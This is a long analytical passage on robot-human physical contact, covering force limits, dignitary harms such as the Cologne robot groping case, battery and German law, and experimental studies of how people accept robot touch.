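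Among older people, losing balance is the bigger problem. *Elevator-Related Injuries to Older Adults in the United States, 1990 to 2006* estimates that people aged 65 and over had 44,870 injuries, 51 per cent of them from slips, trips or falls. About one in seven of those injured were admitted to hospital, and more than 40 per cent of those admitted had a broken hip. The estimates do not show how many people a door had pushed, or how hard, so they cannot be used to test a particular force limit.

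### One limit, group limits or personal limits

The simplest rule sets one limit for the weakest person a robot can be expected to meet. The robot does not have to recognize who is vulnerable, so the rule also protects people whose condition is invisible, but it can make the robot very slow. Doubling the median threshold of the children with arthritis to allow for brief contact gives a limit of about 21 newtons. The formula would then let a 4-kilogram arm approach an adult's chest at 0.07 m/s instead of 0.93 m/s, so reaching forward 60 centimetres would take almost nine seconds. Even this limit would be too high for half of those children, because it is based on their median threshold.

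Overly cautious limits can also rule out useful contact altogether, as *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) points out. A robot that may never push with more than 21 newtons cannot hold up someone who is about to fall. Functional touch therefore needs its own limits, based on the task and the harm that would follow if the robot did not help.

Separate limits for each group would let a robot move faster near healthy adults. Paez-Granados and Billard suggest that robots recognise vulnerable people by labelling them by age or gender, within privacy rules. Mistaking an adult for a child would delay the robot by a few seconds, but the opposite mistake can injure the child. A robot that passes 200 children a day and recognises 99 per cent of them would still treat two as adults every day.

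Age and gender are also poor substitutes for the physical traits that matter. A camera cannot detect arthritis, a pacemaker or an early pregnancy, but it can measure the height of someone's head. That is enough for the robot to slow its hands near a child, a short adult or a wheelchair user without guessing anyone's age. If the measurement is uncertain, the robot can assume that a head is within reach.

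Personal limits work best where the same few people use a robot every day, as in a home or a care ward. But someone has to measure or estimate each person's limits, update them after an illness or an operation, and store sensitive health data. The robot also has to identify each person correctly every time, including when a visitor sits in the patient's chair.

The trade-offs favour strict default limits for strangers. Head height is the one feature that a robot in a public place should always check. Looser limits are defensible for a known person and a specific task, provided the robot returns to the default whenever it is unsure who is in front of it. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that every safety claim name the intended users, the task and the permitted kinds of contact. An honest claim for a humanoid tested only on healthy adults would therefore exclude most places open to children.

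## Harms that a force limit does not measure

The limits described so far are all meant to prevent pain, injury or falls. A contact can stay far below them and still cause a dignitary harm, meaning a wrong to a person's standing or to their control over their own body. A robot can also cause such a harm without touching the person.

### Touch, obstruction and fear

On the night of 10 to 11 October 2026, two young men took a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall along a busy street in Cologne, Germany. The robot touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). Walsroder Zeitung's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter* (2026) adds that it walked into her from behind. The suspects, aged 16 and 19, reportedly streamed the scene online with their own commentary. Neither report mentions an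 injury.

Videos also show the robot hugging other women in the street. A hug can be gentle, but someone who has not agreed to it suddenly has a machine's arms around her and may not know how to get free.

People can also object to being moved or held like a thing. The American Law Institute's draft *§ 103. Battery* (2015) cites an Alabama dispute in which an employee said her supervisor had grabbed her arm and pulled her back during an argument about lateness. The supervisor said she had reached for the arm to lead the employee into an office to talk in private. A care robot could cause a similar dispute by taking a resident with dementia by the elbow and turning him away from the front door.

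A robot can restrict someone's movement without touching them. In 2019 a delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped on the kerb ramp that Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, needed to get off a busy road. She described being stuck in the road as the traffic lights changed. A humanoid that stops in a narrow corridor or doorway can also trap someone there, even though stopping is the correct response to a person nearby under speed and separation monitoring.

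In March 2026, an elderly woman in Macao was looking at her phone when she noticed a robot behind her. It startled her, and she went to hospital. Police told the operator to avoid causing "danger or alarm" to passers-by, according to CBS News. Daily Tribune's *Bot startles woman* (2026) reports no physical contact or injury. A force sensor on the robot would therefore have recorded nothing, although some safety standards list mental stress as a hazard.

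Mok's *Robot 'arrested' after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* describes the woman angrily confronting the robot, but an employee of a tutoring centre was operating it, according to Lusa's *Macau* (2026). If a home robot passes difficult tasks to a remote worker, the person in control may be much harder to find. The owner may have accepted this arrangement when buying the robot, but CLM, an American insurance claims association, points out that visitors never agreed to anything. A visitor whom the robot helps up from the sofa might object strongly on learning that a stranger was watching through its cameras and moving its hands.

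### Why no threshold separates help from violation

If a contact rule considers only force, pressure, speed, duration and body region, it must permit or forbid any two contacts with the same values together. When one of those contacts is acceptable and the other is not, the rule gets one of them wrong, wherever its limits are set.

The American Law Institute's draft gives a clear example of a harm that a force limit does not measure. Before a caesarean, a patient tells her surgeon that her beliefs forbid any man except her husband to touch her while she is unclothed. The surgeon promises to respect this and tells the staff. A male nurse who considers the request foolish assists anyway and touches her. The same movements would be ordinary care for a patient who had not objected.

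Other pairs differ in purpose, intention or the identity of the person in control:

| Contact | Acceptable or excusable | Wrong | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse touches a patient during surgery | She has no objection | She has refused contact with men | Permission |
| A robot hugs someone in the street | She asked for a hug | She did not want one | Permission |
| A robot holds someone's elbow | It steadies him as he stands up | It stops him leaving | Purpose |
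| A passenger's hand lands on a stranger's breast | He meant to tap her shoulder, but the train lurched | He meant to touch her breast | Intention |
| A robot washes a patient | A nurse she knows is steering it | A stranger is secretly steering it | Who is in control |

The pairs about permission are the strongest evidence because a refusal is a fact about the person touched, and it matters whether or not the robot has intentions. The train example is weaker because it depends on what the passenger intended, and a robot may have no intentions in the relevant sense.

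More detailed measurements would distinguish some contacts that involve the same force. A grope often lasts longer than an accidental brush, and stroking differs from tapping. A robot could use these differences to avoid movements that people usually find offensive. But such measurements cannot help when the only difference is that one person said no five minutes earlier. Force limits are still useful for preventing injury, but a contact rule also needs other information.

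Lower limits would not solve the problem either. A person who weighs 70 kilograms presses on the floor with about 690 newtons, so a robot must push with about 140 newtons to support a fifth of that weight. A hand on someone's buttocks may press with only 2 newtons, so a limit low enough to forbid that touch would also prevent the robot from helping anyone stand. With a limit of 1 newton, the weight of 100 grams, the robot could hardly wipe a face or fasten a shoe, but it could still corner or frighten people.

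Lowering a force limit would forbid help that requires strength before it forbade offensive touches. Gentler help, such as wiping someone's mouth, may take no more force than an offensive touch, so a lower limit would forbid both at about the same point.

### What a region limit achieves

The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 reflect how much force each part of the body tolerates, not how intimate contact there is. The pelvis and thighs tolerate force well, so they have two of the three highest limits for clamping. The pelvis is the closest match to where the Cologne robot touched the girl, and its limit is 180 newtons. A hand resting there with a force of 5 newtons would be at less than 3 per cent of the limit.

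A separate ban on touching the breasts, buttocks and genitals would be much more useful than a force limit here. According to the American Law Institute's draft, tapping someone's shoulder to get her attention is not offensive, but tapping her buttocks for the same purpose surely is. The ban would rule out the second tap and allow the first. It would also barely restrict a robot's work in a shop or hotel, where the robot has no reason to touch those parts of anyone's body.

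To prevent a case like the one in Cologne, the ban would have to cover every part of the robot, since that robot walked into the girl with its body. It would also have to override the operator's commands. Even then, it would not stop thrusting movements that touch nobody.

A ban on touching certain body regions needs exceptions for care work. A robot that washes a patient or changes an incontinence pad must touch intimate areas, and one that catches a falling person may not have time to choose where to put its hands. The ban would also still allow unwanted contact elsewhere, such as tapping the shoulder of someone who had told the robot to keep away. It is therefore a good default for robots among strangers, but it cannot replace permission.

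### Offensive contact in common law

The common law has for centuries treated harmless but offensive contact mostly as battery. A person commits battery by intentionally causing a harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented. US courts often consult the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. The second Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Assault and Battery*, defines a contact as offensive if it offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity.

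Hurt feelings alone do not meet this test. Under the 2015 draft, juries should consider how the people know each other, where the contact happens, the kind of touch and the intent of the person touching. The American Law Institute's *Sixth Circuit Cites Torts Restatement in Battery Opinion* (2017) describes a law professor who sued after a former interim dean squeezed his shoulder. The federal appeals court found that touching a colleague's shoulder to get his attention was normal in a workplace, and the professor lost.

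The best-known American case involved no contact with the body. Fisher, a Black mathematician who worked for NASA, was queuing for lunch at a conference in a Houston hotel when the hotel club's manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club could not serve a Black man. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.* (Greenhill, 1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that this was battery. It reasoned that an object in someone's hand is so closely connected with the body that grabbing it invades the person, and that the core of the wrong is the indignity. Fisher received 400 dollars for his humiliation and 500 dollars in punitive damages.

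The same reasoning could apply to a robot that pulls a walking stick or phone out of someone's hand. A household robot clearing the table might take a guest's plate with almost the same movement as the club manager. Without his racist words and intention to exclude, the act would probably count as clumsiness.

Consent is harder to transfer to robots. The drafts in the American Law Institute's *Torts* distinguish actual consent, which a person can revoke, from apparent and presumed consent. They also exempt minor contacts that are clearly socially justifiable. Presumed consent allows a stranger to tap someone's shoulder without asking. It depends on shared customs, and people have few of these for robots yet, so someone who accepts a tap from a stranger may not accept one from a robot.

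According to an abstract on LexBlog (2026), Kenneth Simons, who led the work on the new Restatement of these wrongs, also considers "implied consent" too vague to be useful on its own. That is a good reason to distrust any claim that people agree to be touched by a robot simply by entering a shopping centre.

The institute has struggled to decide when a person should be liable for contact that most people accept but the person touched finds offensive. Its 2015 draft imposed liability for touching someone while knowing that they would find the contact highly offensive, unless avoiding it was unduly burdensome or liability would violate public policy. The Daily Signal objected that shaking hands with someone afraid of germs could then become battery. Members voted in 2017 to remove this rule, and a 2019 draft instead bases liability on whether the person's primary purpose in making the contact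 was to offend. The institute published the finished volume in April 2026 (*Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*).

A test of purpose works poorly for robots. A robot can easily store a person's request to keep away, but it touches people to complete a task, and its owner rarely wants to offend anyone. A person who has refused contact may still have a successful claim under the general test, because ignoring a clear refusal can itself offend a reasonable sense of dignity.

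### Whose intention counts

Battery requires intent, so liability depends heavily on how the robot came to touch someone. An operator who deliberately steers the robot's hand onto a stranger is responsible, even though the machine makes the contact, because the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers contact that a person causes indirectly.

American courts have also treated a robot's work as its operators' own. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* describes a dispute over a shipwreck nearly one and a half miles underwater. The salvage team had sent robots that transmitted live images and could move objects on command, and the court accepted this as possession of the wreck. The case was about property, but its reasoning suggests that operators could also commit battery through a robot.

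An owner who programs a robot to grope people, or tells it to hug someone who has refused, also intends the contact. Employers may be liable for what their operators do. The hotel in Fisher's case was liable because the manager held a managerial position and was doing his job, even though the jury found that the hotel had not approved his conduct. *Mitigating Employer Liability Risk Under Sex Assault Rule* (Lynam, Sand and Adams, 2025) reports that the American Law Institute has since approved wider employer liability for certain sexual assaults by employees. That change could affect companies that employ remote operators.

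The difficult case is a learned controller that puts a hand in the wrong place without anyone intending it. The second Restatement explicitly excludes liability for merely offensive contact caused by carelessness or recklessness. Knowing about a serious risk is not enough to establish intention, because the comment reproduced in St. Thomas University's *Orientation Materials August 2017 Case Reading* (2017) requires a person to know with substantial certainty that the contact will happen. Courts are unlikely to find that a maker intended to touch a particular person just because it was sure that one of its 10,000 robots would touch someone offensively this year.

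Negligence and product liability claims do not fill the gap well, because they usually require an injury or damaged property. If a careless maker's robot bruises someone, that person has a familiar claim, but someone it gently gropes by mistake may have none. Makers therefore have less financial reason to prevent the groping. The American Law Institute began a project on liability for AI in October 2024, but *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* bases it on the existing doctrines that create this gap.

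### Bodily integrity in German and European law

The Cologne case raises the same problem in German criminal law. Schebitz's *Roboter belästigt 16-Jährige* (2026) considers the offences of sexual harassment, sexual assault and insult. Sexual harassment means physically touching another person in a sexual manner and thereby harassing them. The wording does not mention touching through a machine. Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) asks whether the criminal law is adequate for such cases.

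If the suspects deliberately steered the robot into the girl, the natural view is that they used it as a tool, though a court would have to accept that. ABC News reported that investigators were examining whether the movements were preprogrammed or controlled live. The answer would not settle the question of intent, because someone who starts a stored sequence next to a stranger can intend the result just as much as someone using a joystick. All three offences require intent, so none would cover a learned controller's mistake.

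German civil law offers broader protection. The Civil Code gives people a claim against anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures their body, health, freedom or certain other rights. Courts count among these a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. A careless robot maker or owner could therefore be liable for degrading contact that causes no injury. However, courts award money for violations of this right only in serious cases, so a person would probably receive none for an unwanted tap on the shoulder.

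European human rights law also obliges governments to protect people's physical and moral integrity. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to private life includes this integrity. It found that the Netherlands had failed to protect a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability, because a gap in Dutch criminal law had prevented the prosecution of a man accused of sexually abusing her. A country whose criminal law did not cover sexual assault through a robot might face a similar complaint.

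### Dignity in care and robotics

Writers on robot ethics usually discuss these harms in terms of dignity. In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) define dignity as respect for people's intrinsic worth, vulnerability and autonomy, a definition they take from a recent roadmap for responsible robotics. They treat dignity as a red line for certain uses of robots and warn against assuming that a lonely older person will benefit from a humanoid companion, which some older people who live alone find infantilising.

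A red line of this kind can rule out a whole product, but it gives little guidance on whether a care robot may take someone's arm. The paper's advice on privacy is more practical. It recommends that people be able to see when a robot is sensing them, revoke their consent and negotiate its presence, and the same conditions make sense for touch.

Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and human dignity* (2014) examines the use of robots in care for older people. Sharkey notes that writers use "dignity" in contradictory ways and turns to the capability approach, which focuses on what a person is actually able to do and be. Bodily integrity is a central capability in Martha Nussbaum's version. On this account, a robot supports a frail person's dignity when it gives them more control over their life and damages it when it takes control away.

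A robot can lift a man with the same forces and either increase or reduce his independence. He gains independence if he can call the robot to help him to the toilet, but loses some if it takes him at fixed times, whether he wants to go or not. Amanda and Noel Sharkey have warned that robot care could make older people feel more like objects and less in control.

Too much protection can also take control away from the person it protects. In *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025), professional dancers, some of them disabled, improvised with robot arms and wanted close contact. When a dancer moved an arm too fast, a built-in limit froze it and ended the dance. The researchers avoided overprotecting the disabled dancers because they considered that paternalistic. An observer's unease is a poor test of whether a contact is welcome. In one scene, a dancer brushed her back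 against a robot while the person at the emergency stop watched uncomfortably.

### The objection that dignity is too vague

An engineer might reply that none of this can go into a specification. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin made a similar criticism of medical ethics, calling dignity a useless concept that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy.

Macklin's criticism is partly helpful, because it is a reason to replace the word "dignity" with conditions that someone can check. A contact rule can require that the person has agreed, that the robot withdraws after a refusal, that the person can leave, and that they know who is in control. But these conditions protect autonomy, which does not cover every harm. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to agree or refuse, and staff or robots can still handle him roughly, expose him needlessly or move him as if he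 were an object.

Dealing with the harms one at a time also helps. Simons rejects a proposal to merge all dignitary wrongs into one, because battery, false imprisonment and intrusion into a private place are distinct. The harms a robot can cause are distinct too, and preventing them requires different information. A robot needs information about exits to follow a rule against cornering people, and information about consent to follow a rule against unwanted hugs.

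A jury decides after the event whether contact offended a reasonable sense of dignity, and it has time to hear both sides and consider current customs. A robot has to decide beforehand, often in less than a second, so it needs simpler conditions than a court does. Those conditions will still leave some cases unclear, and the robot should then ask or keep its distance.

### The objection that a machine cannot insult anyone

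One objection is that a robot's touch cannot be an insult, because an insult expresses contempt and a robot presumably feels none. The law gives this objection some support. In the American Law Institute's draft, a three-year-old who deliberately touches a stranger's breast on the subway commits no battery, because the contact has no sexual purpose and so does not offend a reasonable sense of dignity. A robot arguably has no sexual purpose either.

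But there are often people responsible for the robot. In Cologne, two young men had brought it into the street, and ABC News describes bystanders laughing as one of them shouted at it and pulled it back. If the men used the robot to humiliate the girl, they insulted her. The robot's lack of contempt doesn't change that, just as a camera's lack of contempt wouldn't matter if someone used it to spy on her.

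Dignitary harm includes losing control over one's own body, which can happen whatever the toucher is thinking. Someone whom a robot holds by the wrist cannot leave, even if nobody intended to keep them there. But people also care whether someone meant to degrade them, so the view quoted in Walsroder Zeitung's headline, that it makes no difference to the victim whether a robot was involved, is too strong.

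A learned controller's mistake may not be an insult, but people still chose to put the robot among strangers. If they knew that it sometimes grabbed people, and they provided no way to refuse or get free, they can fairly be blamed for the result. If they took every reasonable precaution and the robot's hand slipped once, the case is closer to one passenger bumping into another when a train lurches. The robot should then let go, step back and apologise, and the person should be able to find out who is responsible for the robot.

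## When people accept being touched by a robot

People follow detailed rules about who may touch them and where, although few could write the rules down. Psychologists have mapped these rules for touch between people. The experiments with robots are much smaller, and they include both robots touching people and people touching robots.

### Where people let other people touch them

For *Topography of social touching depends on emotional bonds between humans* (2015), Suvilehto, Glerean and colleagues asked 1,368 adults in Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom to colour in outlines of the body online, showing where each person on a list could touch them. The list included people such as their mother, a male cousin and a female stranger. Participants also rated their emotional bond with each person from 1 to 10.

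Participants let their partner touch them almost anywhere, close relatives and friends mainly on the head and upper body, and strangers only on the hands. They let only the people emotionally closest to them touch their buttocks and genitals. Participants coloured a larger area as acceptable to touch when the emotional bond was stronger, and the bond explained 54 per cent of the variation in area, averaged over the five countries. How recently they had seen someone made almost no difference (a correlation of -0.08). If the same holds for robots, people will not let a robot touch more of their body just because they pass it in the lobby every day.

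Although the team found that strangers may touch the hands, a robot cannot assume that most people would let it take their hand. The team counted an area as touchable if its average colouring was reliably above zero, and in such a large sample a minority of participants can produce that result.

The averages are also a poor guide to individuals, so a robot using a perfect map of them would still often misjudge what a particular person would accept. *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching* (Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2019) compared 386 of the British participants with 255 people in Japan. The emotional bond, the pleasantness of the touch and the country together explained 85 per cent of the variation between the averages for each kind of relationship, but only 20 per cent of the variation between individual answers.

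Country alone explained 0.4 per cent of the variation, and strangers were limited to the hands in both countries. More Japanese participants accepted touch from female relatives on the legs and bottom, while more British participants let male strangers touch their hands. The British also rated touch from nearly everyone as more pleasant. In the five-country study, Finns accepted touch on a larger area than Italians did, which surprised the Finnish and Italian researchers. National stereotypes are therefore a poor basis for a robot's settings.

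The toucher's sex mattered more than the participant's country. Leaving partners aside, the British and Japanese participants let women touch 18 per cent of their body on average and men 12 per cent. The gap was about twice as large among female participants as among male ones. Neither study covered robots, so these results don't show whether a robot with a female voice could touch people more freely.

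### The force map and the social map

The table compares these answers with the clamping limits in ISO/TS 15066:

| Body region | Force limit for clamping (N) | Who may touch it, according to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | Anyone, including strangers |
| Face | 65 | Partner, close relatives and friends |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | Partner, close relatives and friends |
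| Thighs and knees | 220 | Partner, and others depending on the bond, but not strangers |
| Pelvis | 180 | Not strangers |
| Buttocks | No entry | Only the emotionally closest people |
| Genitals | No entry | Only the emotionally closest people |

How hard a robot may press on a part of the body is largely unrelated to whether strangers may touch it. A robot may press harder on a stranger's thigh or pelvis than on their hand, although the hand is the only one of the three that strangers may touch. The face, however, has both a low force limit and restricted social access.

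In another part of the 2015 study, Suvilehto and colleagues asked 76 Finns to mark where their bodies were sensitive to pain, touch and pleasure. They compared these maps with the areas where permission depended most on the relationship. The match was closest for pleasure (a correlation of 0.45) and weakest for pain (0.21). Participants reported their own impressions of their sensitivity, and no thresholds were measured, but the results also suggest that a limit derived from pain or injury is a poor predictor of social permission.

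A robot that touches people on purpose therefore has to respect both maps. It should touch strangers only on the hands, with a force well under 140 newtons, and preferably after asking.

Care work needs exceptions to the social map, and the purpose of a touch matters even when the carer is human. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) summarises a hospice study in which older patients were comfortable with nurses' touch only when it was task-related and on the arm or shoulder.

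### The same wipe with two explanations

Chen and colleagues tested whether purpose also matters when the carer is a robot. They had 56 students take turns lying on a bed in a simulated hospital room, next to Cody, a wheeled robot with two arms and a flat, towel-covered hand. Cody reached over and wiped the student's forearm for about seven seconds. The students knew that the robot would imitate nursing tasks, but not that it would touch them.

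The movement was the same for everyone, but the robot told half the students that it was cleaning them and reassured the other half that everything would be all right. Afterwards, 1 of the 28 students in the cleaning group agreed that they would have preferred no touch, compared with 10 of the 28 in the comfort group. The stated purpose accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in these ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.15). Students also rated cleaning as more necessary than comforting (4.8 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale).

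The average force was 2.4 newtons, or 1.5 per cent of the clamping limit for the forearm, so the objections had little to do with force. Charles Kemp, one of the study's researchers, said in a Georgia Tech statement (2011) that making robots safe and effective would not be enough if people misread the robots' intentions.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of purpose. The cleaning message mentioned the touch and the reassuring message did not, so the comfort group also received less explanation. The researchers excluded six people who had misunderstood what the robot was doing. That is reasonable in a test of perceived purpose, but a robot in a real hospital would touch such people too.

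### Whether a warning helps

Half the students in each group heard the robot's message before the touch and half heard it afterwards. Students who heard the message first reported being more aroused, meaning more alert or agitated (partial eta squared 0.17), although the researchers had expected a warning to help. Those students also had a stronger preference for no touch, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

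This is weak evidence against warning people. In the comfort version, the "warning" was the same general reassurance, so only half of the warned students were told that a touch was coming. Some said the sudden voice had startled them. Of the 15 students who suggested a warning as an improvement, 11 had not received one.

A later experiment found the opposite. In *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021), people in a similar hospital setting reported feeling more comfortable and safer when Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, announced the contact. They also liked the robot more.

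Cody's movement may itself have warned the students. The arm took seven seconds to reach them, and when the robot had not yet spoken, their skin conductance rose during the reach. Skin conductance increases with sweating and is a common measure of arousal. A robot that reaches out quickly or from behind does not give this warning, so a spoken announcement is more important. Preferably, the announcement is calm, names the touch and leaves time to refuse.

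All 56 students let the robot Cody wipe their arm a second time, but their positive mood fell from 27.6 to 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. Boredom may explain the drop. Even so, a good first reaction does not guarantee that people will welcome the same touch every day.

### Pats on the hand

Hoffmann and Krämer studied touch with no practical purpose. In their experiment, 48 students in Germany talked about their studies with NAO, a plastic humanoid 57 centimetres tall. For half of them, the robot leaned forward four times and patted the back of their hand, while for the others it made the same movement in the air. The researchers kept each student's hand within reach by asking them to rest it on a box that supposedly measured skin conductance.

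None of the students pulled their hand away when the robot patted it, though this means less because they had been told to keep it on the box. Students smiled or laughed at 55 of the 96 pats, compared with 26 of the 96 gestures in the air. Some took the pats as a sign of affection and others as emphasis for what the robot was saying. One student was terrified at first because she thought the robot had broken.

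During one of the pats, the robot suggested a course in business English. Of the students who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 in the touch group agreed, compared with 10 of 21 in the other group. Hoffmann and Krämer report a medium-sized effect (φ = 0.35), but it rests on a difference of seven people, and an exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

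Agreeing to a course also doesn't mean that a person accepts the touch. If a pat makes people more compliant without their noticing, that is a reason to restrict patting, especially by robots that sell things or look after dependent people.

The other results were mixed. Students the robot patted felt somewhat better during the conversation and had fewer negative feelings afterwards, each by about half a standard deviation. But the researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, neither result would be significant. The pats did not make students feel closer to the robot or rate it more favourably. Slightly more of the patted students helped the experimenter pick up dropped papers (13 of 23, against 9 of 23 of the others), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

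Hoffmann and Krämer review earlier studies whose results conflict in much the same way. In one, people kept at a dull task for longer when a small robot stroked their hand. In another, a robot's touch on the shoulder during a frightening film had no effect on people's heart rate, stress hormones, opinion of the robot or willingness to donate money. The robots, situations and types of touch all differed, so nobody can tell which of these caused the conflicting results.

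Hoffmann's earlier dissertation, *That Robot Touch that Means so Much* (Hoffmann, 2017), examined some of these factors. It includes interviews, a survey and an online experiment in which 482 people judged photographs of people and robots touching. Whether people found a touch desirable depended on the robot's shape and size, their own attitudes to touch and to robots, how intimate the touch was, and who was touching whom. Photographs let researchers compare many robots and kinds of touch, but looking at a picture of a hug is very different from being hugged. The dissertation also describes a laboratory experiment on laughing, compliance and helping. This is probably the experiment published in 2021, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

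### People touching robots

Experiments in which people touch the robot are easier to run safely. *Touching a Mechanical Body* (Li, Ju and Reeves, 2017) describes one disguised as an anatomy lesson. A NAO robot asked 31 people at Stanford University to touch or point to 13 parts of its body while a sensor measured their skin conductance. The researchers sorted the parts by how often people touch them on each other.

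Touching the robot's rarely touched parts, such as the buttocks and genitals, caused more physiological arousal than touching its hands or feet, but pointing to those parts did not. The robot had no modelled buttocks or genitals, so participants were reacting to the names and positions of these parts. Li and colleagues interpret the arousal as discomfort, but skin conductance cannot distinguish discomfort from amusement or curiosity.

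The result is also fragile. The difference between touching and pointing only just reached significance (p = 0.049, eta squared 0.10). All participants received the 26 requests in the same order, so growing familiarity may have affected some body parts more than others. *Human–Robot Intimacy*, a review of research on robots as intimate companions, describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which touching a robot's head caused more arousal than touching its buttocks.

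The more recent *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues, 2026) examined how 32 people in Italy touched iCub, a child-sized humanoid, to express eight emotions and messages, such as love, anger and gratitude. The analysis covers 30 of them. When they could touch the robot anywhere, they mostly chose the upper arms, torso and hands. Touches expressing gratitude were especially common on the hands, and those expressing love and comfort were relatively common on the back.

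No participant touched the robot's pelvis or buttocks, although each had 24 free choices. Part of the reason may be that participants sat facing the robot, which also made its legs and back less likely to be touched. But they were free to stand up, and some did reach its back. They likely applied at least some of the rules for touching human bodies to the robot.

Participants felt closer to iCub after touching it, even though it had not responded to their touch. About 30 per cent also changed their view of its social role, such as stranger, friend or colleague.

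People also touch robots for practical reasons. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction*, 12 people used touch to make a virtual humanoid turn round, move aside or stop putting balls in the wrong place. Someone who pushes a robot out of the way is not consenting to be pushed by it.

### Why one direction does not predict the other

A person who touches a robot chooses the place, the force and the moment, and can stop at any time. When the robot does the touching, it controls all of these unless the person can refuse or move away. Someone who willingly holds iCub's face in both hands may therefore object if the robot reaches for theirs. The maps of human touch give good reason to expect that people would object to a robot touching their pelvis, but the fact that people avoid touching a robot's pelvis does not prove it.

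An experiment with 21 people and a Pepper robot compared people touching the robot with the robot touching people. Participants touched and pointed to the robot's hand and buttocks, and let the robot touch their hand. The robot also asked permission to touch their buttocks, but never did. Skin conductance peaked higher when people touched the robot, but rose faster when the robot touched them or asked to. In interviews, 16 of the 21 said they had felt more aroused when the robot took the initiative.

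Average skin conductance did not differ between hands and buttocks, so the experiment did not reproduce the main finding of Li and colleagues. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 42 participants to detect a moderate effect.

When the robot asked permission, 17 of the 21 participants said yes and the other four were unsure how to answer. Yet eight participants chose this request as the least comfortable part of the experiment, and four had trouble understanding the robot's speech. Some may have said yes out of politeness, curiosity or confusion. A robot that asks permission therefore has to make sure that the person has understood, and should treat a hesitant yes as a no.

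### Who and what the experiments leave out

The people in these studies differ greatly from the public in a shopping centre. Chen and colleagues tested 18- to 29-year-olds, nearly 90 per cent of them engineering students, and the students in Hoffmann and Krämer's experiment had an average age of 21. None of the robot experiments included children, and the "patients" in the nursing study were healthy. The social maps cover five European countries and Japan, but not China, where most of the robot shows described earlier took place.

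Hoffmann and Krämer also excluded one woman from their analysis because she strongly disliked touch and her answers were far from the average. That makes sense for measuring a typical reaction, but she may be the most important participant for a contact rule, which has to protect people who do not want to be touched.

The robots were also unusually harmless. NAO weighs 5.5 kilograms, iCub stood on a base with a supporting rod, and Cody moved its soft-jointed arm slowly while an experimenter sat ready to stop it. Size and shape affected what people accepted in Hoffmann's dissertation, so a student's reaction to NAO is weak evidence of how the same student would react to a 65-kilogram machine that walks up and might fall.

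Above all, the participants had volunteered to meet a robot, unlike bystanders, and those in Cody's experiment had heard beforehand that unwanted contact was possible. The closest thing to evidence about bystanders is the reaction to incidents such as those in Cologne and Macao, but people report such incidents because they went badly.

Even if the public were like the volunteers, the samples are too small to show that objections are rare. None of Cody's 56 participants refused a second touch, but that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, if a robot at an airport tried to touch 500 travellers a day, about 25 of them would not want it to.

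Researchers could address this gap by having a robot offer handshakes in a public place, from a distance and with an easy way to walk past, and counting how many people decline. Such a trial would measure refusals directly and avoid the ethical problem of having full-size humanoids touch strangers without warning.

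## Contact rules that include purpose, permission and preference

The experiments on touch suggest that a contact rule should cover why the robot is touching someone, whether that person has agreed, and what they find comfortable. Researchers have built robots that use this information, but even the best-developed examples use only part of it.

### Comfort limits for each part of the body

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for robot arms that help people wash or dress. These tasks often involve several contacts at once. A robot that reaches across someone in bed to wipe their far arm may also press on their stomach and shoulder.

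The team first surveyed 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Participants saw a sketch of a soft, inflated home robot and marked where it could touch them on a body map with 37 regions, for each of three purposes: functional assistance, emergencies and sympathy. They chose the arms and hands most often, and the upper and lower back mainly for firm support. Few chose the buttocks or genitals for any purpose.

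The team turned these answers into a force limit for each region:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often participants chose the region ÷ how often they chose the most popular region)

The pain limits come from the later Fraunhofer article by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues. For a region with a pain limit of 100 newtons, the comfort limit is 70 newtons if participants chose that region most often, and 35 newtons if they chose it half as often as the most popular region.

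The formula wrongly treats reluctance to be touched as a wish for gentler touch. If participants chose a region only 5 per cent as often as the most popular one, its limit would still be 3.5 newtons, enough for a robot to rest its hand on someone's buttocks. The formula also has no term for the purpose of contact, although the survey included questions about it.

### Ranking contacts that conflict

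Sometimes the robot cannot satisfy every limit at once, because easing the pressure on the shoulder increases it on the stomach. PrioriTouch therefore ranks the objectives of following the planned path and keeping the force on each body part below its limit. The first objective has full use of the arm, and each lower one may use only movements that do not disturb those above it, much as a person can move an elbow while keeping the hand flat on a table. If the stomach ranks above the wiping path, the robot wipes only as far as it can without exceeding the stomach's force limit.

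The best ranking differs from person to person, so the robot learns it from complaints. If someone says their stomach hurts a bit, the software records the body part and a request for slightly less force. The robot then adjusts the limit, moves its arm to a safe position and tests other rankings in a simulation of itself and the person.

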